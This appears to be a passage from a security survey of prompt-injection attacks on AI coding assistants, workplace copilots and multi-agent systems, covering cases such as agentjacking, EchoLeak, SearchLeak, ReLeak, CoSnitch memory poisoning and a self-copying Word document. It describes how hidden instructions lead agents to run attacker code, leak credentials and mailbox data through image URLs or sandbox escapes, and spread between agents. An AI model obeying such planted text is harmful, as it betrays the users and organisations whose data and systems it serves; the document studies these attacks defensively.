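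Success rates for individual attacks varied widely around those averages. Codex and Claude Code gave away the machine's network address in every trial and never changed file permissions as the attacker wanted. A synthetic login key reached the attacker's server in 93% of trials on Codex and 60% on Claude Code. When the researchers rewrote the file-permission attack in vaguer diagnostic language, it succeeded in 47% of trials on Codex and 40% on Claude Code. The products' earlier resistance had therefore depended partly on recognising suspicious wording.

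In another experiment, Fu and colleagues put identical malicious text in three different places and used the same simple agent framework throughout.

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log related to the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message returned by the service | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The agent had been asked to read the text in every case, so exposure alone cannot explain the difference. An error message appears right after the agent does something, and debugging mostly involves acting on error messages. The low rates for the document are encouraging, but they do not apply to rule files, which an assistant loads as instructions.

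A general warning in the system prompt that error messages might be unsafe did little to stop the attacks, which still succeeded 95% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66% on GPT-5.4-mini. Explicit prohibitions reduced these rates to 6% and 11%, but the agents then completed only 61% and 21% of a matching set of legitimate tasks.

### Agentjacking and the error tracker

The experiments by Fu and colleagues required the attacker to control part of the software under development. In June 2026, the security company Tenet Security showed that a complete outsider could also deliver a false error message, and named the attack "agentjacking".

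Attackers can send commands to coding assistants through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. A website using Sentry includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can report problems, and anyone can copy the key to send their own reports. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes reports containing a false "Resolution" section, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks an assistant to fix the outstanding errors, the assistant fetches the reports through Sentry's MCP server, follows the false advice and runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine. The attacker can then obtain access keys and the addresses of private code repositories.

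Muncaster (2026), in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, writes that Tenet reported an 85% success rate across assistants including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The assistants ran the code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data, which fits Fu and colleagues' findings on general warnings. Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning those with a usable public key. These organisations would be at risk only if their developers also let an assistant read Sentry reports and run commands. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in a large number.

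Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June, six days before publishing. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry agreed that the weakness existed but would not change the underlying design. It described the problem as "technically not defensible" and added only a filter for one string of text. Sentry has a point, because a service that accepts reports from any visitor's browser cannot easily tell which ones are false. Sentry could still make a stranger's text harder to confuse with its own advice, though the role-marker experiments described earlier suggest that this would help only sometimes.

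### Pull requests and borrowed permissions

Agentjacking depends on the commands an assistant can run, while an attack through Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, depends on the pages and projects the victim can open. Underhill (2026) reported the Azure DevOps attack that July in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*.

An attacker hides instructions in a pull request description, using HTML that doesn't show on the page. When a colleague with wider access asks an assistant to review the change, the assistant reads the description through the Azure DevOps MCP server and acts with the reviewer's credentials. According to ThreatCluster's *Azure DevOps MCP Server Vulnerability Enables AI Agent Hijacking* (2026), the assistant could open confidential wiki pages, start jobs in restricted projects and leak what it found. In this confused deputy attack,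 the attacker gains more when the reviewer has wider access.

Maloyan and Namiot describe a similar attack through GitHub's MCP server. An outsider posted an issue on a public project, and the assistant that read it had a token that also covered its owner's private projects. The assistant could copy private material into a pull request that the attacker could read. No permission check failed, because the token allowed every step. A separate token for the public project would have prevented the assistant from reading the private material.

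### IDEsaster and features of the code editor

Some attacks succeed even though the assistant itself never runs a command or contacts the attacker. In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 flaws of various kinds in AI code editors and extensions, collectively named IDEsaster. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with built-in tools for running and testing programs. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. The Hacker News (2025) reports that 24 of the flaws had received CVE identifiers, which are entries in a public register of software vulnerabilities.

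Marzouk's attacks begin with injected text, then use tool calls that the assistant can make without asking the user, and end with an editor feature that existed long before language models were added. In one attack, the assistant reads a sensitive file and writes an ordinary data file that refers to the attacker's web address. The editor automatically contacts that address to check the data file's format, and the request carries the stolen information. In another, the assistant edits the project's settings so that the editor starts the attacker's program instead of one of its usual helper programs.

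Both attacks require only permission to read and write project files, which many assistants grant by default. Someone deciding whether to allow automatic edits would probably not think of a settings file as a way to run programs. Marzouk blames the makers of AI editors for leaving the underlying editor out of their threat models. They treat old features as safe "because they've been there for years", although those features were designed for a human who chose when to use them.

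Anthropic addressed the attacks on Claude Code with a security warning. In August 2025, Microsoft patched a Copilot flaw that let the assistant switch off its own approval prompts by editing a settings file. Since then, users have had to take explicit action to enable automatic approval, according to Maloyan and Namiot. The patch blocks one of the most damaging things an injection could achieve, but it does not prevent the injection itself.

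### Ordinary software flaws in AI tools

Reports about coding assistants often mix prompt injection with conventional bugs. One way to separate them is to ask whether the attack would still work without the model.

A flaw in Codex's command-line program, which The Hacker News covered alongside IDEsaster, let anyone who could alter a project's configuration files run commands on the user's machine. When the program started, it read those files and ran the commands listed there for MCP servers without asking the user. The program executed the commands itself, so an attacker didn't need to mislead the model.

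*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable flaw in Claude Code. A poisoned configuration file ran code before the developer saw the dialog asking whether to trust the project, so careful prompting or reviewing commands would not have helped.

A vendor can fully fix flaws like these by making the program wait for permission before it runs the commands, and an engineer can write a test to confirm that it does. Agentjacking has no equivalent fix. Sentry accepts a report, the MCP server delivers it, and the assistant runs a command it has permission to run, all as designed. The mistake is that the model treats the advice as genuine, and a fix for one wording may not work for another.

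Liu and colleagues list a flaw in Cursor versions before 2.0 that allowed a web page with hidden instructions to make the assistant run commands without approval. A company can restore the missing approval step by installing an update, but the model may still follow the hidden instructions and propose a harmful command. The developer then has to notice that the command is harmful before approving it.

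Attackers can also chain weaknesses. *NomShub Vulnerability Chain Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Coding Tools* (Underhill, 2026) describes a chain in an AI-powered editor that gave attackers lasting command-line access once a developer opened a malicious repository. Fixing any weakness the chain depends on stops the attack, so conventional patches help even when the injection itself has no complete fix.

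### Assistants in build pipelines

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has to wait for a developer to open a project, review a change or ask about an error. Many software projects have a build pipeline, which starts jobs automatically when someone posts an issue or proposes a change. Developers have begun to use agents in these jobs to sort issues, label pull requests, suggest code or reply to contributors.

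An outsider who can post an issue can then both start the agent and write part of its context. Nobody is watching to question a strange command. The job may also hold secrets, such as tokens for changing the code or publishing a new version. If an attacker steals a publishing token, the damage can reach everyone who installs the software.

In December 2025, the security company Aikido named a class of attacks on such agents PromptPwnd. Injected text in a vulnerable pipeline made them use privileged tools, which could leak information or run code. According to The Hacker News, Aikido's Rein Daelman said that any repository using AI for jobs like sorting issues was at risk. That is too broad if taken literally, because an agent that can only choose among five labels, in a job without secrets, might mislabel an issue, but an attacker could do little else with it.

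The researcher Aonan Guan demonstrated the more serious case with an attack named "Comment and Control". VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* reports that instructions in pull request titles, issues and comments made Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent leak keys and tokens from the jobs they ran in.

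The agents could post the stolen secrets on GitHub, in a comment or a code change, so the attacker did not need a server to receive them. A firewall that blocked every other destination would not have stopped the leak, because an agent that answers contributors must be able to post on GitHub. The project's owners can keep secrets out of any job that reads strangers' text, or have the agent draft replies for separate software to check and post.

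### The review of 78 studies and its 85% figure

In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot tried to bring this scattered research together. They found 183 papers, kept 78, and classified the attacks by delivery, modality and propagation. Delivery is how the text arrives, whether directly from the user, indirectly through content, or through a protocol such as MCP. Modality is its form, which may be plain text, code whose meaning misleads the model, or images and sound. Propagation is what happens afterwards. An attack can end after one action, persist in settings or memory, or spread to other projects and agents.

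The scheme is useful because it can classify one attack on every dimension. For example, a poisoned rule file that changes the assistant's settings arrives indirectly, consists of plain text and persists. But no dimension covers the assistant's permissions, which determined most of the harm in the Azure DevOps and pipeline cases.

The review's best-known claim is that attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against state-of-the-art defences when the attacker adapts to them. It is easy to read this as the chance that an attack on today's Cursor or Claude Code will work. Maloyan and Namiot ran no experiments of their own, and they say that their rates come mainly from three sources, which measured different things:

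- MCPSecBench, a set of tests for MCP systems, found that over 85% of its attacks compromised at least one platform. An attack that worked on one product and failed on all the others would count.
- IDEsaster is a collection of flaws and has no success rate.
- A study by Nasr and colleagues let adaptive attackers loose on six systems for detecting injections. The attackers got past them 78 to 93% of the time, and only three of the six rates were above 85%.

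These sources cannot be combined into a rate for any product. The study of detectors comes closest to supporting the claim, and it is good evidence that a filter's advertised performance may collapse once attackers study the filter. But it tested filters alone, whereas a coding assistant also has a model that may refuse, limits on what it can run and perhaps a person reviewing its commands. Each vendor changes these safeguards from month to month.

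The review also misreports AIShellJack's results. It lists data exfiltration as the most successful goal, at 84%, and persistence as the least successful, at 41%. In the original results, exfiltration had the lowest success rate of any goal. The 84% and 41% figures are the highest and lowest overall rates among the projects, tools and models that Liu and colleagues tested. A security team that relied on the review might prioritize the wrong threats.

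### Confirmed compromises

Researchers staged nearly all the attacks described so far. People have also tampered with coding tools or their extensions in real incidents, although prompt injection played little or no part in some of them.

A hacker got into a plugin for Amazon's AI coding tool and planted an instruction to delete files from users' computers, according to Feedbagel's *Security Flaw in Amazon's AI Coding Tool Exposes Risks in Generative AI*. Because the instruction came with the tool itself, working only on trusted code and connecting only to known servers would not have protected users.

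JetBrains, which makes code editors, has published a list of at least 14 malicious plugins that posed as AI coding aids, most with "DeepSeek" in their names. The company advised users to check their code for exposed AI provider tokens, the keys that give access to paid models. The plugins exploited developers' interest in AI tools, but they are ordinary malware, since a plugin can steal a key without deceiving a model.

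Malicious skills often combine prompt injection with conventional malware. Liu and colleagues report in their 2026 article that the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the largest public registries in early 2026 and found critical security problems in 13.4% of them, including credential theft, hidden backdoors and data exfiltration. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% contained both. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review and no signature to show who had written it.

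## How an incoming email can leak company data through a workplace copilot

An attacker may need only an employee's email address to target a workplace copilot, because companies accept mail from strangers and the copilot searches the employee's mailbox along with everything else the employee can open.

### From the inbox to the answer

Suppose a finance manager asks her company's copilot what prices the company has agreed with a supplier. The week before, a stranger sent her an email about supplier payments, and she never opened it. The email contains instructions for the copilot to look up the agreed prices and present them in a certain way.

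The copilot searches her mailbox, files and chats for passages related to her question. It finds the contract, a few internal messages and the stranger's email, and the software puts them all into the model's context. The context now contains both the attacker's instructions and the company's confidential prices. If the model follows the instructions, its answer will include an image or other element that makes a computer contact the attacker's server and send it the prices.

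Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the copilot reads the email without the victim having to open it, click a link or approve anything. The term is slightly misleading, since nothing happens until the victim asks the copilot a question that brings up the email. The attacker can't choose when that happens and can't reach an employee who never uses the copilot. But the attack doesn't depend on one particular question, because an email that covers several everyday subjects can turn up in searches about any of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes that EchoLeak, an early attack of this kind, did not rely on "specific user behavior".

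Spam and virus filters have little to detect in such an email because it needs no attachment and its wording can be ordinary. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Microsoft 365 Copilot did not carry out direct orders in emails, but researchers deceived it with instructions that looked like legitimate requests. The company restructuring email in OpenAI's example worked in much the same way.

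### Why access rights do not stop the leak

A workplace copilot normally retrieves only what its user has permission to open. In the example, the file server checks the finance manager's permissions and releases the contract because she is allowed to read it. The attacker has no account and never contacts the file server, so the server receives no unauthorised request to refuse.

The check that would help comes later, just before the prices are sent out, and would have to establish whether text from that contract may go to that server. File permissions control only who can read a document, so the company relies on the reader's judgement about where to send it. With a copilot, part of that judgement passes to a model that a stranger can influence.

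The damage therefore depends on whose copilot the attacker reaches. An email to a trainee might expose a few project folders, while the same email to a finance director could expose unpublished results.

### Image addresses and other exits

Data can leave through parts of an answer that don't appear to send anything, such as an image. The browser automatically requests the image from the address given. If the copilot has written a contract price into that address, the price appears in the log of the server that receives the request, even if no image exists there. A link can carry data in the same way, but someone normally has to click it first.

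Web developers can limit these requests with a content security policy, which lists the sites a page may load images, fonts and other material from. The policy has to permit some sites, and if a permitted site fetches other addresses on request, an attacker can use it as a relay. The browser allows the request because it goes to an approved site, and the policy doesn't control what that site's servers do next.

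The rules may also differ by type of content. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a flaw in Microsoft's copilots, where the policy was looser for fonts than for other content. A page could send data to an outside server by requesting a font from it. At first the user had to open a preview of the page, but the researcher then looked for a way to make Copilot switch to the preview by itself.

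### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim told Microsoft at the time and published the details in June, once Microsoft had dealt with the problem. Techworm dates the fix to May.

The attack needed one email, which any outsider could send, and could expose a user's emails, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams chats. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how it got past several defences in turn. The email first evaded a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise injected instructions. Unusual formatting then hid a link in Copilot's answer from a step that removed outside links. Finally, the data left in the address of an image, through a Microsoft Teams service that the content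 security policy permitted.

Aim called the underlying weakness an "LLM scope violation", in which someone manipulates a model into leaking information beyond its intended context. The term describes the result well, but the cause is the lack of a boundary between instructions and data.

Reddy and Gujral's title calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use. There is no public evidence that anyone used it to steal data.

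### SearchLeak and the route through Bing

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on the search feature in the business version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack began only if the victim clicked a link, which the attacker could send by email or any messaging service.

Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, breaks the attack into three steps:

1. The link opened Copilot's search page with a query already filled in. Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms, so it searched the victim's mailbox and wrote what it found into an image address.
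2. Copilot normally converted the formatting code in its answers into harmless text, but it did so only after finishing the answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image.
3. The content security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it permitted Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search fetches pictures from addresses that users supply, so its servers passed the data on.

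The second and third steps are types of bug that web developers have known about for years. Taler points out that the attack needed all three steps. The injected query let the attacker put an image into the answer, the delay kept Copilot from making the image harmless, and using Bing kept the browser from refusing the request.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but its score on the standard severity scale was only 6.5 out of 10, according to The Next Web, because the victim had to click a link. HackingPassion, a security blog, gives EchoLeak's score as 9.3. The practical difference may be smaller than the gap in scores, because the SearchLeak link led to a genuine Microsoft address. Tools that block suspicious links would have let it through, and an employee who checked the domain would have found nothing wrong.

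Microsoft fixed the flaw in June, according to TechRadar. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) reported no known exploitation.

Varonis had used the first step before, in its Reprompt attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, which also started with a link containing a query. The Next Web reports that Varonis told Microsoft about Reprompt in August 2025 and that Microsoft patched it in January 2026. The business version remained open to a similar attack until June. Taler was surprised that the technique also worked on that version, which is supposed to have additional safeguards.

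### The three ReLeak attacks

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, each a zero-click chain for stealing data. It comes from the same team as EchoLeak, which now works as Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025.

All three attacks start with an email that the victim never opens. When the victim later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email, follows the instructions hidden in it and gathers confidential data that the victim has access to. The attacks differ in how they send the data out.

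The first used an image in Copilot's answer. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, compares this route to SearchLeak, which had needed at least one click.

In the second attack, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address, and saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's servers then processed the file in the background and followed the link. In Cato's tests, the data arrived between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026). The user did not need to open the file and could have already closed Copilot.

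The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no network connection. Cato's researchers got around the isolation, so a program could send the data directly to an outside server. Antipov notes that Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves such sandboxes. A customer who read it could reasonably have ruled out this kind of attack. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

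Cato reported the attacks between 29 July and 20 August 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) matches each attack to its fix. Microsoft fixed the flaw in the code interpreter on 17 September, four to seven weeks after the report. It fixed the saved files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November, about three months after the report. Microsoft made all the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

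Cato knew of no real attacks or affected customers. This is only mildly reassuring, because an outside security company can see little of what happens in other companies' Microsoft accounts. Microsoft is much better able to search for past attacks, since its servers made the final request in all three.

### What each fix changed

The five attacks have a good deal in common. None has any publicly known use by criminals.

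| Attack | Entry | What the victim did | Exit channel | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Image address, through Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Link containing a query | Clicked the link | Image address, through Bing | June 2026 |
| ReLeak, image (CVE-2026-124115) | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Image address, through Bing | 15 November 2026 |
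| ReLeak, saved file (CVE-2026-124132) | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Link that Microsoft's servers followed | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Direct request from the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |

A vendor can stop an attack that has several necessary steps by blocking any one of them. Microsoft could have stopped SearchLeak by treating the query only as search terms, cleaning the answer before the browser displayed it, or preventing Bing from acting as a relay. But each fix alone would have left the other two weaknesses available to an attacker who found another way to exploit them.

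Something like this seems to have happened with Bing. Microsoft patched SearchLeak in June, but within about ten weeks Cato had reported another attack that made Copilot leak data through Bing. The June patch may have dealt with the query or the delay and left the relay alone. Or Microsoft may have changed Bing, and Cato found a different way through it.

The effect of the EchoLeak fix is harder to trace. EchoLeak's exact formatting and its relay through Teams may well have stopped working, but by the summer of 2026 a stranger's email could again get past Microsoft's injection filter, reach Copilot's context and leak confidential data through an image URL.

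The ReLeak fixes are clearer. Pixel Magazine reports that they closed the three routes by which data left. Each fix acts only on that last step, and nothing published about them suggests that Copilot has become better at detecting a stranger's instructions. Faisal reports that Cato sees Copilot's failure to detect them as the underlying weakness, and that Microsoft's protections against injection blocked none of the three attacks.

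So an email can probably still influence what Copilot writes, even where it can no longer make Copilot send data out. Suppose the stranger's email gives new bank details for the supplier, and the finance manager asks Copilot where to send the next payment. If Copilot repeats the false details and the manager uses them, the money goes to the attacker. Blocking the ways data can leave the company doesn't prevent this, because no data has to leave.

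### Do the fixes make copilots safer?

Critics often argue that AI vendors fix individual attacks while the class of attack persists. The Copilot cases are fairly good evidence that the class persists. EchoLeak and the first ReLeak attack got in the same way, targeted the same kind of victim and sent data out in almost the same way, although Microsoft had more than a year between them to improve its defences. Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made."

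New features also add ways for data to leak while Microsoft fixes old ones. The second and third ReLeak attacks depended on Copilot's ability to save files and run code, so they would not work on a chatbot that only displays text. A company that counted Microsoft's fixes but not its new features would misjudge its risk.

The opposing view is that each fix closes a real route for data to leave and makes the next attack harder. An attacker who copied the published EchoLeak technique in late 2025 would presumably have failed. SearchLeak needed a click and two conventional bugs on top of the injection, and the third ReLeak attack needed a way out of a sandbox. Microsoft applies fixes on its own servers, so each one protects every customer at once, whereas the makers of coding assistants often have to wait for users to install an update. In every case in the table, Microsoft had the fix in place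 before the researchers published the details.

It is less certain that attacks are taking more effort. Antipov describes how Cato's specialists found the ReLeak attacks by directing AI agents, which produced test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. If agents can do much of the searching, a harder target does not necessarily take more of an attacker's time.

The number of published attacks doesn't answer the question either. Researchers focus on Copilot because so many companies use it, and Cato and Varonis both sell security products, so they benefit from finding flaws in it. Official records don't help much. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a record dated 7 May, concerns another flaw in Copilot's business chat, and Microsoft has published a separate record under the same title. Adding up such records would not give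 the number of successful injections, because "information disclosure" also covers leaks with no injected text.

The evidence so far suggests that Microsoft's fixes help but don't solve the problem. Microsoft has stopped particular attacks before any criminals were known to have used them. But an outsider's email can still direct Copilot to confidential data, and researchers have repeatedly found new routes for sending that data out. A company deciding whether to connect a copilot to its mailboxes should assume that at least one such route is open at any given time. Some designs block whole categories of routes in advance, instead of one address at a time.

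### Similar attacks on other vendors' assistants

Most of the detailed public cases involve Microsoft's products, but other companies' assistants share the weakness. The Gemini calendar invitation described earlier reached Google's assistant in much the same way as an email reaches Copilot. HackingPassion lists several ChatGPT flaws that the security companies Radware and Tenable found in late 2025, and reports that OpenAI patched them that December.

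The closest parallel is ForcedLeak, which Noma Security disclosed in September 2025. It affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. An outsider filled in a public enquiry form on a company's website, and its contents went into the customer database. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions in the form, collected other customer records and put them into an image address. The content security policy permitted the address because it belonged to a domain that Salesforce had once trusted. The registration had since expired, and the researchers bought the domain for five dollars. In response, Salesforce restricted its agents to a list of trusted addresses.

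Noma Security reported a similar attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise that December, called GeminiJack. The attacker's instructions could arrive in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email, and an employee's ordinary search brought them into Gemini's context. The attack sent the results out in an image's web address. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise worked with its underlying search system.

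In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a related attack on Slack's assistant. A message in a public channel could make the assistant put a secret from someone's private channel into a link. This attack was harder to carry out because the attacker needed access to the company's Slack workspace and the victim had to click the link.

These cases are older than SearchLeak and ReLeak, so they are weak evidence of how the same products would perform today. They do suggest that the Copilot attacks can't easily be blamed on one company's carelessness. Four vendors built assistants that combined strangers' text with private records and then displayed links or images, and researchers got data out of all four. An old entry on a list of trusted sites made the Salesforce leak possible, much as Bing did at Microsoft. Taler recommends reviewing such lists for any service that fetches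 addresses on a user's behalf. Customers can do this for their own applications, but not for the lists inside a vendor's product.

### When employees ask for what they should not see

Extractive abuse of a copilot involves no outsider and no hidden text, and over-broad file permissions make it easy.

In many organisations, far more people can open some files than the files' owners realise. Someone may have shared a folder with the whole company for a project that ended years ago, or created a link that works for every employee. A new file placed in a shared folder usually gets the folder's permissions. For a long time this did little harm, because an employee who wanted the salary spreadsheet had to know it existed and roughly where to look.

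A copilot removes that obstacle. The employee can ask in plain language what regional managers earn, and the search will find the spreadsheet even if its name doesn't indicate what it contains. The copilot can also combine facts from several documents. A calendar entry, a travel booking and a draft announcement may each be harmless, but together they can reveal that the company is about to buy a competitor.

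Here the copilot uses the employee's own access rights on the employee's behalf, as its makers intended, so it is not a confused deputy. The file server has a record that the employee may read the file, but not that this access was unintended.

A tool that runs on its own account can be a confused deputy, like the backup program described earlier, and needs the same check on the rights of the person asking. If an internal helpdesk agent can read every personnel file, restricting an employee's permissions does not protect those files, because the agent uses its own permissions.

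### What permission clean-up can achieve

The usual remedy for over-broad access is to go through the organisation's files and remove permissions that people do not need. This addresses the cause of extractive abuse through a copilot. Once only the payroll team can open the salary spreadsheet, no one else can retrieve it through the copilot, however they phrase the request, because the file server enforces the permissions whatever the model does.

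Removing unnecessary permissions also limits what an outsider can steal, because an attacker who takes control of a trainee's copilot by email can reach only what the trainee can open. ThaiCERT recommended reviewing data permissions in response to SearchLeak, and the same reasoning applies to ReLeak.

But it can't protect data from attacks on the people who need that data. Taler lists earnings reports, salary information and acquisition plans among the files that SearchLeak could have exposed, and somebody has to be able to read each of these. An attacker who wants them will write to finance staff, whose names and email addresses are often easy to find and who are supposed to have access to the files.

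The mailbox is an even harder problem because every employee needs access to their own email, which often contains password-reset links and the one-time codes that websites send to confirm a login. In Varonis' demonstration, SearchLeak took the subject line of an email containing a security code. An attacker who obtains such a code before it expires may be able to get into another account. Reviewing file permissions would not have prevented this, because the victim was supposed to have access to the email.

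## How injected instructions persist and spread in agents

The attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot mostly ended within one answer, and the user's next question started a new search. An agent, however, often leaves notes and files that it or another agent will read later.

### What a loop of tool calls adds

An agent reads more untrusted content per task. A copilot answering one question may read a handful of passages, while an agent comparing suppliers may open fifty web pages. If each page has a probability p of containing an instruction that the model follows, and the pages are independent, the probability that at least one of n pages succeeds is

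1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and fifty pages, this comes to about 39%. The 1% is illustrative, and the true figure for ordinary web pages is probably far lower. But a failure rate that seems tolerable for a single answer may not be for an agent that reads many pages.

One deception can also lead to more actions in an agent. The news-summarising tool described earlier could only write a slanted summary, but an agent that accepts a false instruction partway through a task can go on to search files, run code and send messages without any more text from the attacker.

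The loop also turns earlier outputs into later inputs. Suppose the agent comparing suppliers reads a page that says company policy favours a certain firm, and copies this into its notes. The software could have labelled the page as untrusted, but the next day it loads the agent's own notes, with nothing to show that the claim came from an outside source. Planted text can return in the same way through documents, messages between agents and an assistant's memory.

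### Memory poisoning and CoSnitch

Many assistants have a memory, a store of notes about the user that the software adds to later conversations so that people don't have to repeat their preferences. If an attacker can write to this memory, a single visit to a web page can affect everything the assistant says afterwards.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how injected instructions persisted in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The researchers published a web page with hidden instructions and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot produced a normal-looking summary, but it also called its own memory function and saved the attacker's text. From then on, the text was part of every conversation that user had with Copilot. In one demonstration, the researchers planted a note that a known software vulnerability posed no risk.

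Changing a password, ending all sessions or re-enrolling a device did not remove the note, because it was tied to the account, not to a login. The note stays until the user finds the entry in the memory settings and deletes it, although Varonis calls the change permanent. Many users do not know those settings exist.

CoSnitch included two other flaws. One let a link run the attacker's prompt as soon as the page loaded, and the other let Copilot send data out by fetching a web address that contained the data. Varonis describes the chain as a one-click attack, but the memory flaw didn't need such a link, because the victim only had to ask for a summary of a malicious page.

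Microsoft gave CoSnitch the identifier CVE-2026-24301 and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft finished patching them on 18 August 2026. The Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* says customers don't need to do anything. That advice is reasonable for the flaws themselves, but a patch that prevents new memory entries does not necessarily delete old ones. Anyone who used Copilot to summarise unfamiliar pages before August may still find it useful to check Copilot's memory.

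Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch. But it also says the memory write leaves no log entry that security software would flag, so there would probably be little evidence even if someone had.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, had a similar weakness. Embrace The Red describes attacks on its memory, including one that left a lasting entry and stole data. Microsoft has patched these flaws too, under CVE-2026-24299.

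### Word documents that copy the instructions

Unlike a poisoned memory, which affects one user, a poisoned document can reach anyone who later uses it as a source. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated this with Copilot in Microsoft Word and published the results in *Context Collapse, Part 3* on his blog, En Klype Salt, on 28 July 2026.

In Måløy's example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. The employee gives the analysis to Copilot as source material for a financial report. Hidden instructions in the analysis make Copilot change the company's own figures in the report and then copy the instructions into it. When a colleague later uses the report as a source for another one, the same thing happens again, without the attacker's original document.

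*Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes the attack, which could halve the numbers in a report. The instructions were in white text, invisible against the page, but Word removes colour and font size before passing a document to the model. The instruction to copy the text forward looked like a rule for keeping track of sources.

Unlike ReLeak, this attack does not need a way to send data out. It puts a wrong number in a document that people trust, so a firewall has no suspicious traffic to block. The injected instructions also spread through a colleague's genuine report, so advice to be wary of strangers' files helps only at the first step.

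Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. Microsoft then tried two fixes:

| Date | What Microsoft changed | What Måløy found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Introduced a new "Edit with Copilot" feature | By 9 April the original wording had stopped working, but he reproduced the attack that day with a different task |
| 14 July | Upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5 | On 15 July he reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the still newer GPT-5.6 |

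The first fix stopped one version of the attack. The second relied on a better model to recognise the instructions, but an even better model still followed them. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports that Måløy then gave Microsoft two more weeks to try another fix. On the day of publication, 144 days after the first report, Copilot could still alter a document and copy the instructions into it.

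Måløy described the class of attack but withheld the exact text, because no robust mitigation for it existed. The choice was difficult but probably right, since organisations could not otherwise have known to check their documents. En Klype Salt advises them to treat outside documents as untrusted, review every attachment before giving it to Copilot, and check the result before sharing it. A reader who compares the figures with the originals would catch the alteration, but the hidden text is harder to catch because it is invisible on the page.

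The study does not report how often the attack succeeds. The attack spreads only as fast as people reuse documents, because someone has to choose an infected file as a source each time. A false figure in a quarterly report might take months to reach a second department. Agents that message each other directly can spread an attack without this delay.

### Spread between agents

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a worm that consisted only of a message. The researchers tested it on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, exchanged messages and traded goods. They sent one agent a message, presented as a relay game, with instructions to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back and forward the instructions to another agent.

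The message reached all six agents in the test group. Each agent disclosed the data and chose the next recipient itself. The message then came back to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their tool-use limits. By then it had used over 100 model calls at the owners' expense.

In another test on the platform, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against a second agent and nudged a few others to support it. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. These tests show that such attacks can spread, but a single run with six agents is too little to estimate a success rate reliably.

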